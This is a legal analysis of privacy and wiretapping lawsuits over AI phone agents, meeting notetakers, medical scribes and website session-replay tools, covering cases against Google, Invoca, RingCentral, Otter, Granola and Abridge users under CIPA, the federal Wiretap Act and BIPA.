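She also rejected three narrower defences. Google argued that its software was not a "person" under the statute. She answered that Google is a corporation, which the law treats as a person, and that it had acted through its technology. Google also said the plaintiffs had not shown an interception in transit, but they had alleged that the software transcribed calls and identified what callers wanted in real time. Finally, Google argued that mobile calls might fall outside the statute because it refers to wires,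 lines and cables. She noted that the same passage covers a telephone "instrument" and that every smartphone works as a telephone.

Ambriz's own claim, about a call to a mobile provider, survived under another part of CIPA, section 637.5. That section restricts listening in on subscribers' homes by cable and satellite television companies and anyone who receives their subscriber information. Ambriz made the call from home, and Judge Lin accepted that the provider counted as a cable or satellite television company.

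### Pizza orders, hospice calls and television subscribers

In August 2025, Judge Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also adopted the capability test in Taylor's suit against ConverseNow. She relied on the company's marketing and on its privacy policy, which let it use information to improve its "ordering platform, advertisements, products, and services". Taylor also alleged that ConverseNow's staff sometimes listened to calls to complete difficult orders and help the system learn from them. On those allegations, ConverseNow was using the calls for its own benefit and would probably have lost this motion under the extension test too.

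The judge limited the capability test to deciding whether a vendor is an outsider. The plaintiff must still show that the vendor meant to intercept the call. To win under the separate clause on using information, the plaintiff must also show that the vendor actually used it.

*Taylor* is stranger than the monitoring cases because Taylor was talking to ConverseNow's software itself, not to restaurant staff while the software listened. *Rogers* rests on the idea that people know the person they are speaking to can hear them. Judge Illston's answer, that callers believe they are talking to Domino's, is reasonable, but it means a company can take part in a whole conversation and still count as an outsider to it.

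Invoca, a San Francisco company that sells software for analysing calls between customers and human agents, has lost several early rulings. In 2025, a federal judge in the Eastern District of California applied the capability test in a case against VITAS Healthcare, a hospice operator that used Invoca's software. The judge added that VITAS could also be liable because it had helped Invoca get access to the calls, so other businesses that buy such software may be at risk too.

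Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached a similar result in March 2025 in *Busby v. Invoca, Inc.*, a suit over calls to the television companies DISH and DirecTV. Invoca said it was merely an extension of the two companies. Donato pointed to the plaintiffs' allegations that Invoca was a separate company, took no part in the calls and claimed a right to use them to "market" and "enhance" its own services. He did not need to choose between the tests.

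In the third suit, AT&T customers alleged that Invoca's AI analysed details such as why a person had called and how the call ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Invoca Accused of Recording AT&T Client Calls Without Consent* (2025). On 17 November 2025 the federal court for the Southern District of California refused to dismiss the suit. The court adopted the "mere capability" approach, as Farley and Saladrigas (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, a firm that advises companies, explain in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*. It also found that the customers had sufficiently alleged that Invoca used the data for its own purposes. The court drew on two recent district court decisions, according to Grande's *Software Provider Can't Shake Suit Over AT&T Call Recordings* (2025).

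The choice of test probably made little difference in *Taylor*, *Busby* or the AT&T case, since the plaintiffs in each alleged that the vendor used the calls or claimed the right to. It mattered most in *Ambriz*, where Google could argue that its contracts barred it from using the calls.

Some plaintiffs have lost because they alleged too little about the vendor. Judge Illston listed four suits over website chat software that failed because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the vendor used the chats for anything except serving its clients. In *Cody v. Ring* (2024), the plaintiff alleged that the vendor harvested transcripts, but the court found this too vague even for the capability test.

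### *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* and the federal exception

Megan Lisota phoned a Tru Family Dental clinic several times over two years to ask about appointments. Heartland Dental handled the clinic's administration and used a phone system from RingCentral. RingCentral's software transcribed calls as they happened, summarised them and analysed callers' tone of voice. Heartland used the software to identify callers who had not booked an appointment, and its staff typically rang them back within ten minutes. Lisota sued Heartland and RingCentral in July 2025, only under the federal Wiretap Act.

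In January 2026 Lindsay Jenkins, a federal judge in Chicago, dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026). She first held that Lisota had standing, because secret listening closely resembles intrusion upon seclusion. But under the Wiretap Act interception requires a device, and the Act's definition of a device excludes equipment that a provider of communication services uses "in the ordinary course of its business". Using equipment that falls within this exception is not interception in law, so RingCentral had done nothing illegal and Heartland could not be liable for procuring an interception.

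Judges disagree about what counts as the ordinary course of business. Some read it narrowly and require the provider to show some link between the interception and its ability to supply the service, while others accept any legitimate business purpose. Judge Jenkins held that RingCentral qualified even on the narrow reading. It sold what it called an "AI-powered business communications platform", not just a telephone line, and it could not supply live transcripts and summaries without listening.

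Lisota also objected that RingCentral used calls to refine AI products for other customers. The judge held that this training was at least "incidental" to RingCentral's service because it helped maintain and improve that service. She distinguished earlier rulings against Google and Facebook, which had allegedly scanned private messages to target advertisements. She reasoned that advertising may pay for an email service, but improving a service is much closer to providing it.

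Her reasoning about live transcription is fairly convincing, since a customer who buys transcription cannot have it unless the software listens. Her reasoning about training is weaker, because RingCentral could presumably transcribe the calls without learning from them, and improving another customer's product does not help the clinic that Lisota phoned. Defining a company's ordinary business by what it advertises is also somewhat circular, because a company can then widen its own exception by selling more surveillance.

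Lisota filed an amended complaint on 3 February 2026. It described the AI tools as a separate, optional product, alleged that RingCentral trained its own models on patients' calls and added a claim for intrusion upon seclusion (National Law Review, *When AI Answers the Phone*, 2026). Judge Jenkins dismissed the case again on 24 July. Because Lisota had already had a chance to amend, this dismissal was with prejudice, which means she cannot refile the case (Becker's Dental, *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*). Lisota had argued that the defendants' reading would leave the exception with no limit. The judge replied that the facts "fall well within the one that plainly exists" (quoted in Busch, *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*).

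The exception may not help every vendor, because it protects only providers of wire or electronic communication services. Lisota did not dispute that RingCentral was one. Invoca would have more trouble qualifying because it analyses calls carried by another company's telephone service. In California, section 631's closest equivalent is its exemption for telephone companies and their agents, which at first protected Google on the Verizon call. That exemption does not cover calls to a dentist or a pizza restaurant.

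Even without the exception, one-party consent was an obstacle to Lisota's claim. She meant to phone the clinic, but Heartland's staff may have answered, since Heartland took some calls when the clinic was busy or closed. Under federal law, a participant in a call is a party to it even if the caller meant to reach someone else. If Heartland answered, it could therefore consent to RingCentral's listening. If the clinic's own staff answered, the question was whether the clinic had consented by hiring Heartland, which had hired RingCentral. Judge Jenkins left that question open because neither side had briefed it.

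The federal rule about participants would also help a company like ConverseNow, whose software speaks directly to the caller. If that makes ConverseNow a participant, it would be a party under the Wiretap Act no matter who the caller thought was on the line.

### Does "this call will be recorded" disclose an AI vendor?

Businesses often play a notice at the start of a call. Plaintiffs now argue that a caller who hears it consents to recording by the business, but not to live analysis by a company the notice doesn't mention.

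Judge Donato accepted a version of this argument in *Busby*. DISH had told callers that their calls would be "monitored and recorded for quality assurance or training purposes", and DirecTV's notice was similar. He held that callers had not consented, through these notices, to Invoca recording the calls in the way the plaintiffs alleged. Most people who hear "training" in such a notice probably take it to mean training staff rather than training software on their voices.

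The argument works better under section 631 than under section 632. Someone can agree to a recording and still object to an outsider listening live, the wrong the court identified in *Ribas*. But section 632 protects only confidential communications, and callers who have just heard that DISH is recording them can hardly expect not to be recorded. Judge Donato let the section 632 claim proceed anyway, relying on the part of the definition of "confidential communication" about a person's wish to confine a conversation to its parties. A later court could easily give more weight to what callers expect.

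*Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a suit in California state court, raises the same issue for a voice agent. The plaintiff called a Chipotle restaurant and heard that the call "will be recorded". She alleges that SoundHound's agent then answered, transcribed the conversation, and took her name and credit card number, and that SoundHound kept the information to improve its AI models and shared call data with outside contractors. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) notes that she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that the company is a third party. An honest privacy policy that callers never see can therefore give plaintiffs evidence without obtaining callers' consent.

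The SoundHound plaintiff sued for intrusion upon seclusion and for violations of sections 631, 632 and 632.7 of CIPA and California's unfair competition law, but not under the Wiretap Act. Bleicher and Landis think she left out the federal claim to keep the case in state court, where standing rules can be looser. The outcome in *Lisota* gives plaintiffs another reason to avoid federal law.

Four U.S. Bank customers sued Pegasystems in federal court in Massachusetts on 2 October 2026. Pegasystems sells software that turns both sides of a customer service call into text, suggests next steps to the agent and fills in forms. The plaintiffs say they gave human agents details such as account numbers, balances and dates of birth, and did not know that an outside company was listening. They contend that Pegasystems is an outsider because the audio goes to its own servers, not the bank's, and because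 it can train its models on the calls, according to Richards (2026), in *Pegasystems class action alleges its AI secretly listened to U.S. Bank calls*. Their argument about training applies the capability test.

The plaintiffs rely on California, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania law, and seek $5,000 per violation for Californians and at least $1,000 for people in the other two states. The Massachusetts claim could test the notice argument in a new way, because that state's law forbids secret hearing as well as secret recording. If the bank did announce that it was recording, Pegasystems could argue that nothing was secret, and the plaintiffs would have to respond that Pegasystems' presence on the call was secret.

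### The same call under two contracts

Suppose a woman in Fresno calls a plumber on her mobile. A vendor's AI agent answers in the plumber's name, takes her address and card number, records the call on the vendor's servers and sends the plumber a transcript. Nobody mentions the vendor or the recording. In one version, the contract lets the vendor use calls only to serve the plumber, and the vendor complies. In the other, the contract lets the vendor train its models on calls, and it does.

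| Claim | Contract forbids training | Contract allows training |
|---|---|---|
| Section 631, extension test | Fails: the vendor is the plumber's tool | Can proceed: the vendor uses the call for its own ends |
| Section 631, capability test | Uncertain: can proceed if the judge follows *Ambriz* | Can proceed, even without proof of training |
| Section 632.7, recording a mobile call | Can proceed | Can proceed |
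| Wiretap Act | Fails: the plumber consented | Fails, unless the plaintiff shows a criminal or tortious purpose |

Under the extension test the contract makes the difference, because the vendor becomes an outsider by using the call for its own purposes. The woman could still allege that the vendor had broken its promise, but she would need supporting facts. If the contract allowed training but the vendor had never done any, the vendor should still count as a tool, although a judge might infer from the contract that it had trained on the calls and let the case go to discovery.

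The capability test is harder to apply when a contract forbids training. A judge who followed *Ambriz* would hold that a vendor is capable of training on calls stored on its servers even if it has promised not to. But Google's terms allowed training with a client's permission, and a plaintiff would have less contract language to quote against a vendor that banned training outright. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the suit over chat software, the first complaint failed under the same test because it did not show that Salesforce could use chats for any purpose except passing them to its client, the health provider Kaiser.

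Some judges come close to making the vendor prove that it cannot use the data. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), a suit over a call to Capital One, a judge in Washington state let the claim proceed partly because there was "no evidence" that Amazon's call software was incapable of using the data for other purposes. The terms expressly allowed Amazon to use calls to improve its AI, so the judge could have reached the same result without that remark. If judges applied it to a vendor whose contract forbids such uses, the vendor would need a technical barrier, such as running the software on systems that only the business using it controls.

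The contract also does not excuse the plumber's failure to announce the recording, so the woman could still claim $5,000 under section 632.7 however well the vendor behaved.

An opening message could deal with both problems by stating that another company's AI agent is answering and recording the call, and that that company might use the recording to improve its products. A caller who then placed an order would have trouble denying consent. The WSGR Data Advisor, published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, recommends announcing the recording in every case, and either banning and disabling training or telling callers that a third party runs the agent. It warns that some courts may require both the training ban and the disclosure about the third party.

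## Whose permission does an AI notetaker or medical scribe need?

A business that puts an AI agent on its phone line can play a notice before anyone speaks, but online meetings usually have no such step. One participant switches on an AI notetaker, which transcribes and summarises the discussion. The others may work for different companies in different states and have never dealt with the notetaker's maker. Federal law normally requires only the agreement of the participant who switched it on. California requires everyone's agreement, and the Illinois biometric law requires a written release from each person whose voice the software measures. The same problem arises in clinics, where a doctor may agree to record an appointment without the patient knowing.

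### A bot in the meeting, or a program on one laptop

Otter.ai, a company in Mountain View, California, uses the more visible of the two main designs. Its Otter Notetaker joins a Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams meeting as a participant and sends the audio to Otter's servers, which transcribe it as people speak. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), the first complaint over the product, Justin Brewer relies largely on Otter's own help pages to show whose permission the bot seeks. If the host has no Otter account, the bot asks only the host for permission to join and record. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting platform, the bot may join without asking anyone. Otter can email participants a warning before the meeting, but that setting is off by default.

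Brewer also alleges that only the host can turn the bot off during a meeting, while a rival, Read.ai, lets any participant stop its recording.

According to its privacy policy, Otter trained its AI on audio recordings with identifying details removed, and on transcripts that might still contain personal information. Staff or contractors reviewed particular recordings by hand only with explicit permission, such as when a user ticked a box while rating a transcript. Otter kept personal information for as long as the purposes in its policy required, including training. The plaintiffs argue that this means forever, according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). They also allege that Otter takes screenshots and creates voiceprints to recognise speakers across meetings.

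Granola's notetaker runs on one user's computer and transcribes sound from the microphone and speakers live, without appearing in the list of participants. According to the complaint against the company, which Bleicher and Landis describe, Granola advertises this as an advantage. Users can post a notice in the meeting chat or put a watermark on their video, but both features are off by default.

On its free and business plans, Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the user opts out, which the other people in the meeting cannot do. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* quotes Granola's statement that, even after a user opts out, it "cannot guarantee that anonymized data wasn't used before you changed the setting".

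The maker of a visible bot can argue that someone who sees a participant called Otter Notetaker and keeps talking has agreed to be recorded. Granola, which has no visible bot, can't make that argument. Brewer's complaint seems written to answer it. He claims that he had no reason to suspect that Otter, "as opposed to the Otter accountholder", would obtain and keep the conversation, not that the bot was hidden. Judge Donato accepted a similar distinction in *Busby v. Invoca*, where callers knew that DISH was recording them but not that Invoca was.

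### *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*

Brewer, who lives in San Jacinto, California, and has never had an Otter account, sued Otter on 15 August 2025 over a Zoom meeting that February in which another participant had used its notetaker. Later in August, Jasper and Michael Walker sued Otter under BIPA on behalf of people whose voiceprints it had allegedly collected in Illinois, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection* (2025). By October a judge had combined four suits against Otter, including these two, which made substantially similar claims (Mealey's *Judge Joins Cases Against Otter.ai Related To Notetaker App Privacy Concerns* (2025)).

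The combined complaint contains four groups of claims. The plaintiffs allege that Otter:

- intercepted and recorded conversations in breach of the Wiretap Act and CIPA;
- gained access to participants' computers without authorisation, in breach of a federal anti-hacking law and its California counterpart;
- collected voiceprints without the written release that BIPA requires;
- violated California's unfair competition law and constitutional right to privacy, intruded on their seclusion, and wrongly took and profited from their data.

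Brewer's original complaint proposed a nationwide class that excluded Otter's account holders and any host who had authorised the bot, so the suit is on behalf of people whose permission Otter never sought.

Otter had two main defences. It argued that it only did what its customers asked, which would make it their tool under the extension test and not an outsider. It also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue in federal court because they had suffered no concrete injury. At a hearing on 3 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California said she was "not persuaded" by the standing argument (Miller, 2026, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*).

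In her order ten days later, she found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged an injury from the recording, transcription and retention of their private conversations without consent (MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026)). *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, by O'Connell, who runs a consultancy for wealth managers, gives the most detailed account of which claims survived. It is consistent with the shorter summary in Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

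| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act | Proceeds | Otter plausibly recorded for a tortious purpose |
| CIPA, eavesdropping by a third party | Proceeds for every California plaintiff | Otter allegedly kept and used conversations for itself |
| BIPA | Proceeds | Otter allegedly collected biometric voice data |
| Federal and California computer-access laws | Dismissed | The plaintiffs showed no loss that these laws recognise |
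| Invasion of privacy | Proceeds only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider | The others called their conversations "sensitive" without enough detail |

Most of the dismissals allowed the plaintiffs to amend and try again.

The plaintiffs alleged that Otter kept recordings to provide transcripts to its customers and also to develop its own models and related services. Judge Lee held that this second use made it plausible that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains. On those facts, Otter would probably have lost this point under either the extension or the capability test. If it had kept the recordings only so that its customers could read the transcripts, it would have looked much like the tape recorder in *Rogers*.

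In the ruling, the judge assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and did not find that Otter broke the law, although Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes her as "holding that Otter.ai was a third-party eavesdropper". In discovery, Otter may still be able to show that particular participants consented, or that it never trained on their conversations.

The plaintiffs who lost their privacy claims had said too little about their conversations, as had the first plaintiffs against Google Assistant. According to Clifford Chance, Judge Lee held that calling a conversation "private" or "sensitive" is not enough to allege that it was confidential. The rule probably also matters for claims under CIPA section 632. Section 631 does not require confidentiality, which helps explain why the main CIPA claim survived for every California plaintiff.

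A court needs some detail about the setting to judge whether a person reasonably expected privacy. Under *Flanagan*, though, the number of people in the meeting and whether it was open to the public should matter more than how sensitive the discussion was. The rule also awkwardly requires plaintiffs to describe a private conversation in a public court file to complain that somebody heard it.

### How the crime-tort exception works

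The Wiretap Act claim against Otter depends on the crime-tort exception. Federal law normally requires only one participant's consent, and the account holder took part in the meeting and agreed to the recording. But that consent gives no protection if the interceptor meant to commit a crime or tort. The exception matters beyond California because it allows the plaintiffs to seek damages under federal law for people in states where one person's consent is normally enough.

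A court first asks whether a participant consented and, if so, why the interceptor made the recording. The account holder may only have wanted minutes of the meeting, but the plaintiffs say that Otter was the interceptor and had its own purpose.

The purpose must also have existed at the time of the recording. A person who tapes a call for innocent reasons and decides a month later to use it for blackmail does not fall within the exception. In the Otter case, Brewer alleges that the company built the Notetaker intending to train its models on what it recorded, so the purpose was there from the start.

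Finally, the purpose must be criminal or tortious, which is the hardest requirement for the plaintiffs to meet. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Lee, held in *Sussman* that the intended wrong must be something other than the recording. In *Caro v. Weintraub* (2010), a man had used an iPhone to record a family conversation about a dying woman's will. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that an intent to intrude on the family's privacy did not count, because the recording was the intrusion. In *Planned Parenthood v. Newman* (2022), the Ninth Circuit overturned a jury's Wiretap Act verdict against anti-abortion activists who had secretly filmed the organisation's staff, because the criminal purpose had to be separate from the filming.

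A company does not lose the protection of the federal Wiretap Act's one-party consent rule merely because its recording broke a state law that requires everyone's consent. Otherwise, every recording that violated CIPA would also violate the Wiretap Act, and the federal rule would mean very little in California.

Plaintiffs get round this by focusing on what happens to the recording afterwards. According to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*, the plaintiffs suing Otter allege that it intended to commit intrusion upon seclusion and conversion, which means taking or using someone else's property as one's own. CIPA offers another possible argument, because section 631 makes it a separate offence to use what an illegal listener hears. A vendor that records a meeting to train AI on it could therefore be said to record in order to commit a second offence.

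That argument fits the words of the exception, which covers torts and crimes under both state and federal law. But almost everyone who records a conversation intends to use the recording, so if any later use of an illegal recording were enough, the requirement of a separate purpose would again have no effect. A court that accepted the argument would need a way to distinguish training a commercial model from reading one's own notes.

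Trial judges have disagreed about how to apply the exception. *Brown v. Google* (2021), in the Northern District of California, concerned the tracking of people who browsed in private mode. The judge held that adding the intercepted data to Google's existing profiles of its users was a further use that met the exception. In a 2022 ruling on Meta's tracking software on hospital websites, another judge in the district doubted that the exception applied to a company whose main aim was to make money, not to injure anyone.

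Motive seems a poor dividing line. Blackmail is the standard example of a tortious purpose, and blackmailers usually want money too.

Plaintiffs have had some success with health data. In 2023, in a Minnesota case about tracking software on a health insurer's website, a federal judge allowed a Wiretap Act claim because the insurer had allegedly meant to disclose patients' information in breach of a federal criminal law. But in October 2025, a federal judge in Michigan dismissed a similar claim against Mentavi, an online mental health provider. The plaintiffs had not shown that Mentavi acquired their communications to commit a crime or tort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mentavi Defeats Wiretap Claim in Suit Over Meta Data Disclosure* (2025).

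O'Connell reports that Judge Lee found the theory plausible against Otter, but it may be harder to sustain once there is evidence. Conversion requires property, and judges have often been reluctant to treat a person's data as property. Intrusion consists mainly of the listening itself, which defeated the claim in *Caro*. Judge Lee also dismissed every plaintiff's invasion of privacy claim except that of the plaintiff with the medical call. The exception depends on what Otter intended, not on whether each plaintiff can sue for the result. Still, Otter can now argue that it could not have intended a wrong that most of the plaintiffs failed to describe.

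The contrast with *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* is also hard to justify. The judge in that case treated RingCentral's training on patients' calls as incidental to its phone service. Otter would struggle to use the exception that protected RingCentral, because Zoom, Google or Microsoft carries the meeting. Two companies could train on conversations in the same way, and only the one that did not carry the conversations would be at risk under federal law.

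### *Chamberlain v. Granola*

Tarra Chamberlain of Florida sued Granola on 30 July 2026 in the same federal district. The suit names the company's American and British entities and proposes a nationwide class and a California subclass, according to PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models*. Her claims rely on the Wiretap Act, CIPA sections 631 and 632, California's computer-access and unfair competition laws, and common-law rules on privacy and unjust enrichment. They were still only allegations when Bleicher and Landis described the case in late October.

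Chamberlain's argument about consent is simpler than Brewer's, because people cannot agree to software they do not know is there. Chamberlain also relies on advertising in which Granola told customers that other participants would not see a bot. This makes it hard to argue that those participants' ignorance was an accident.

Granola has a stronger argument than Otter that it is its customer's tool, because a participant runs the software on their own computer, much as Ulrich ran a tape recorder. If nothing the software captured reached Granola, the company would have learned nothing from the meeting, and only the user would have made a recording. But using meeting data for training by default weakens that argument, as it did for Otter. Anonymising the data doesn't solve the problem, because software has to process a conversation before it can remove the names.

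Granola might also argue that it does not intercept anything in transit, because it picks up the other participants' voices from the user's computer after they have arrived. That argument looks weak in California, because section 631 covers a message while someone is receiving it, and the software transcribes people as they speak. Keeping only a transcript and deleting the audio would not help a vendor either, since section 631 forbids learning the contents of a message, whether or not anybody records it.

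The federal claim will probably be the hardest to win. Chamberlain asserts that Granola's violations of CIPA and other laws defeat the user's consent. To satisfy the Ninth Circuit, the complaint must identify an intended wrong separate from capturing the conversation. Training AI on the conversation is the obvious candidate, so the outcome may depend on how far other judges follow Judge Lee.

### What one participant can agree to for the others

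Notetaker companies usually rely on their customers to get consent. Otter's privacy policy asked account holders to "make sure" they had the necessary permissions from co-workers, friends and others. The Otter plaintiffs say Otter was trying to outsource its legal obligations, and Chamberlain makes a similar complaint about Granola.

Under the federal rule, the customer's consent is enough, so the instruction to ask the guests adds little unless the crime-tort exception applies. In California, a customer who hosts a meeting can't consent for the guests, and promising to ask them doesn't count as their consent. The promise may give the vendor a claim against a customer who breaks it. But a vendor that leaves its warning email off by default will find it hard to argue that it expected everyone to have agreed.

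The notetaker's customer can be liable too, because Section 632 applies to participants. A financial adviser who records a confidential meeting with a client in California without asking could owe $5,000, even if the notetaker's maker did nothing wrong. O'Connell warns wealth managers that clients could sue them directly, and advises them to name the tool before the meeting and give people a real chance to decline. ZwillGen advises vendors to obtain the consent themselves or build the product so that nobody can use it without obtaining consent. That would put the duty on the company best able to carry it out, because one change to the software would reach every meeting.

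An AI notetaker can also keep recording after the consent that let it into a meeting no longer applies. On 3 February 2025, Marathon Engineering dismissed Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, in a remote meeting that the notetaker Fireflies.ai was transcribing. Fireflies then sent Waninger a transcript that included what three colleagues said after Waninger had left. One of them hoped the replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man", according to Clifford Chance. Waninger sued for sex discrimination in August 2026.

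That suit is not about wiretapping, but its facts suggest a weakness in relying on one person's consent. If the only participant who agreed to a bot leaves the meeting and the bot keeps recording, there may be no consenting participant left, and the recording could violate even the federal rule. A notetaker that stopped when its user left would avoid this problem.

### When telling speakers apart creates a voiceprint

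A transcript is far more useful if it shows who said what. To work this out from sound alone, software typically cuts the audio into short pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and groups the pieces with similar numbers. It can then label the groups Speaker 1 and Speaker 2 in the transcript. If the company stores the numbers and compares them with later recordings, it can recognise the same person in another meeting.

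Katelin Cruz of Illinois argues that even the first stage can break BIPA. On 18 November 2025, she attended an online meeting of a group called Western Illinois Dreamers, and a participant turned on Fireflies using the group's account. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed that December, Cruz alleges that the software analysed her vocal characteristics to distinguish her as a unique speaker and attributed statements to her in the transcript, "thereby capturing Plaintiff's voiceprint".

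Fireflies can respond that separating two voices does not identify either person, which is true of a transcript that says only "Speaker 1". The strength of that argument in Cruz's case will depend on how the software linked her statements to her. A notetaker may be able to take names from the meeting platform, which already tracks whose microphone is active, without measuring anyone's voice.

A suit against Meta may show how much this distinction matters. In *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of a complaint by Natalie Delgado, an Illinois woman, but let the rest proceed. Meta later sought summary judgment and lost, in a ruling made public in June 2026. The court found a genuine dispute over whether Meta had obtained Delgado's recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To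 Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes that companies take a risk when they process voices in a way that could identify people, even if they never use the data for that purpose. This resembles the capability test under CIPA, where a vendor's promise not to use a conversation may not protect the vendor. BIPA's text partly supports this view because the law regulates collecting voiceprints as well as using them. But any clear recording could identify its speaker with the right software, so courts will have to ask what the company extracted from the recording to avoid treating every voicemail as a voiceprint.

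Under BIPA, a meeting's host cannot consent for the other participants. The written release must come from the person whose voice the company measures or from that person's legally authorised representative. A notetaker that measures voices would therefore need a signature, which can be electronic, from every Illinois participant before it started.

People elsewhere have fewer legal options. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a Californian's suit claiming that Meta had broken an anti-hacking law by collecting a voiceprint through Messenger, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). Judge Lee's dismissal of the computer-access claims against Otter suggests that anti-hacking laws, which mostly concern damage to computers and data, are a poor substitute for a law about voices.

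### Scribes in the examination room

An ambient scribe records a conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it, and drafts the note that the clinician would otherwise type. The draft then goes into the patient's electronic health record. The best-known product in the litigation is Abridge, made by a Pittsburgh company of the same name. Clinicians like scribes because they can look at the patient instead of a screen, but the recording can contain anything a patient might tell a doctor.

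Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego, began using Abridge in April 2025. That July, Jose Saucedo had an appointment at one of its Sharp Rees-Stealy clinics. He sued in San Diego's state court in late November, proposing a class action, and says he learned that the visit had been recorded only when he read his medical notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He is seeking damages and corrections to his medical records. Sharp has said it cannot comment on the litigation, but that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities.

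Saucedo also alleges that Sharp's records falsely stated that patients had consented (KPBS's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (2025)). Saucedo accepts in the complaint that there would be no objection to the tool if Sharp had asked first, according to HealthExec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent*. No court has decided whether the allegation is true.

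A note of consent in the chart would normally be a clinic's best evidence, but if software or habit inserted it whether or not anyone asked, it doesn't show that the patient agreed. Such a note would also suggest that Sharp knew it needed consent, and it could help Saucedo represent other patients. Consent usually differs from person to person, which makes class actions difficult, but if the same sentence appeared in every chart by default, the patients could argue that it was false in the same way for all of them. Sharp could reply that many clinicians did ask, and any surviving audio may show whether they did.

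Patients of two other California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, filed a similar class action on 8 April 2026, this time in federal court. Washington, Gueretta and Matulic's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) challenges the recording of appointments and the transmission of the conversations to outside systems for processing. TechTarget reports that these patients, too, allege that the clinics used Abridge without patients' consent.

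These suits avoid the main dispute in the notetaker cases. Section 632 applies to a doctor who records a confidential conversation just as it does to an outsider, so the patients don't have to prove that Abridge was a third party or that it trained on their appointments. They should also have little trouble showing that a medical appointment was confidential. In most other states, though, the doctor's consent satisfies the wiretap laws, so a patient would need a different legal claim.

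The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main federal health privacy law, allows a clinic to send patients' information to a contractor for treatment and administration without asking them, provided that the contractor signs an agreement to protect it. Patients can't sue under HIPAA. But it leaves stronger state privacy laws in place, so a clinic can comply with HIPAA fully and still owe $5,000 under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) for a recording. Patients can also claim $1,000 under California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, without proving harm, if a provider negligently releases their records.

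HIPAA could also affect the crime-tort exception. Plaintiffs in the hospital website cases argued that the hospitals recorded patients to commit the crime of wrongly disclosing health information. That argument is weaker against a clinic that uses a scribe, because HIPAA permits the clinic to send the recording to the vendor under a proper agreement. It would be stronger if the vendor then used identifiable recordings for its own products without permission. The agreement may allow the vendor to remove identifying details, after which HIPAA no longer restricts what the vendor does with the data, including training a model on it.

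## Can recording a website visit or a customer chat be wiretapping?

Patients are suing over AI scribes, and website visitors are also suing over sites that recorded what they typed, clicked and read, some of them run by hospitals and clinics. Most of these visitors rely on CIPA section 631 and accuse the website's owner of helping a software vendor eavesdrop. The main disputes are whether visitors consented, whether a click or a page address counts as the contents of a communication, and whether the vendor read the communication in transit.

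### What the software sends

To use session replay, a website's owner copies a script, a short piece of code from the vendor, into the page. The script runs in the visitor's browser and sends the vendor's server a record of each click, scroll and key press, usually while the visitor is still on the page. The vendor stores these records in order so that the visit can be played back. Unless the owner sets the tool to hide what people type, the recording can include words that a visitor typed and then deleted.

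Erica Mikulsky, who sued the department store Bloomingdale's, alleged that its replay vendor did more than store recordings of website visits. She said the vendor could also search everyone's sessions and create "fingerprints" to follow people from one website to another, according to the National Law Review's *Split Signals from the Ninth Circuit* (2025).

The chat window on a retailer's site often runs on a vendor's system too. Customers' messages go to the vendor's server, which passes them to the retailer's staff and sends the replies back. The vendor's employees don't need to read any of the messages.

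Advertising scripts such as the Meta Pixel usually send less data than session replay does, mainly the addresses of the pages a person opens and some of the buttons they press. Plaintiffs sue over both under the same clause of section 631, and judges use rulings about one to decide cases about the other.

When a website uses session replay or advertising scripts, the browser sends two messages about the same action, one to the website and one to the vendor. An old telephone tap picked up a single signal as it traveled down the line. This difference causes much of the difficulty in applying the words "in transit".

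### Consent has to come before the recording

In January 2019 Florentino Javier asked for a life insurance quote on a website run by Assurance IQ. According to his complaint, he answered questions about his medical history while a program called TrustedForm made a video of the whole visit, as proof that he had agreed to let insurers contact him. A screen told him only after the last question that clicking "View My Quote" meant accepting the privacy policy. He clicked, and the trial judge held that by doing so he had consented to the recording that had already happened.

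The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2022). It had to predict what the California Supreme Court would say, and two of that court's earlier remarks suggested that consent must come before recording. In *Kearney*, it said that people who want to record a conversation must first inform the others. In *Ribas*, it described CIPA as requiring everyone's consent before another person may listen. Neither remark decided its case, but the Ninth Circuit follows the state court's considered remarks when it applies state law.

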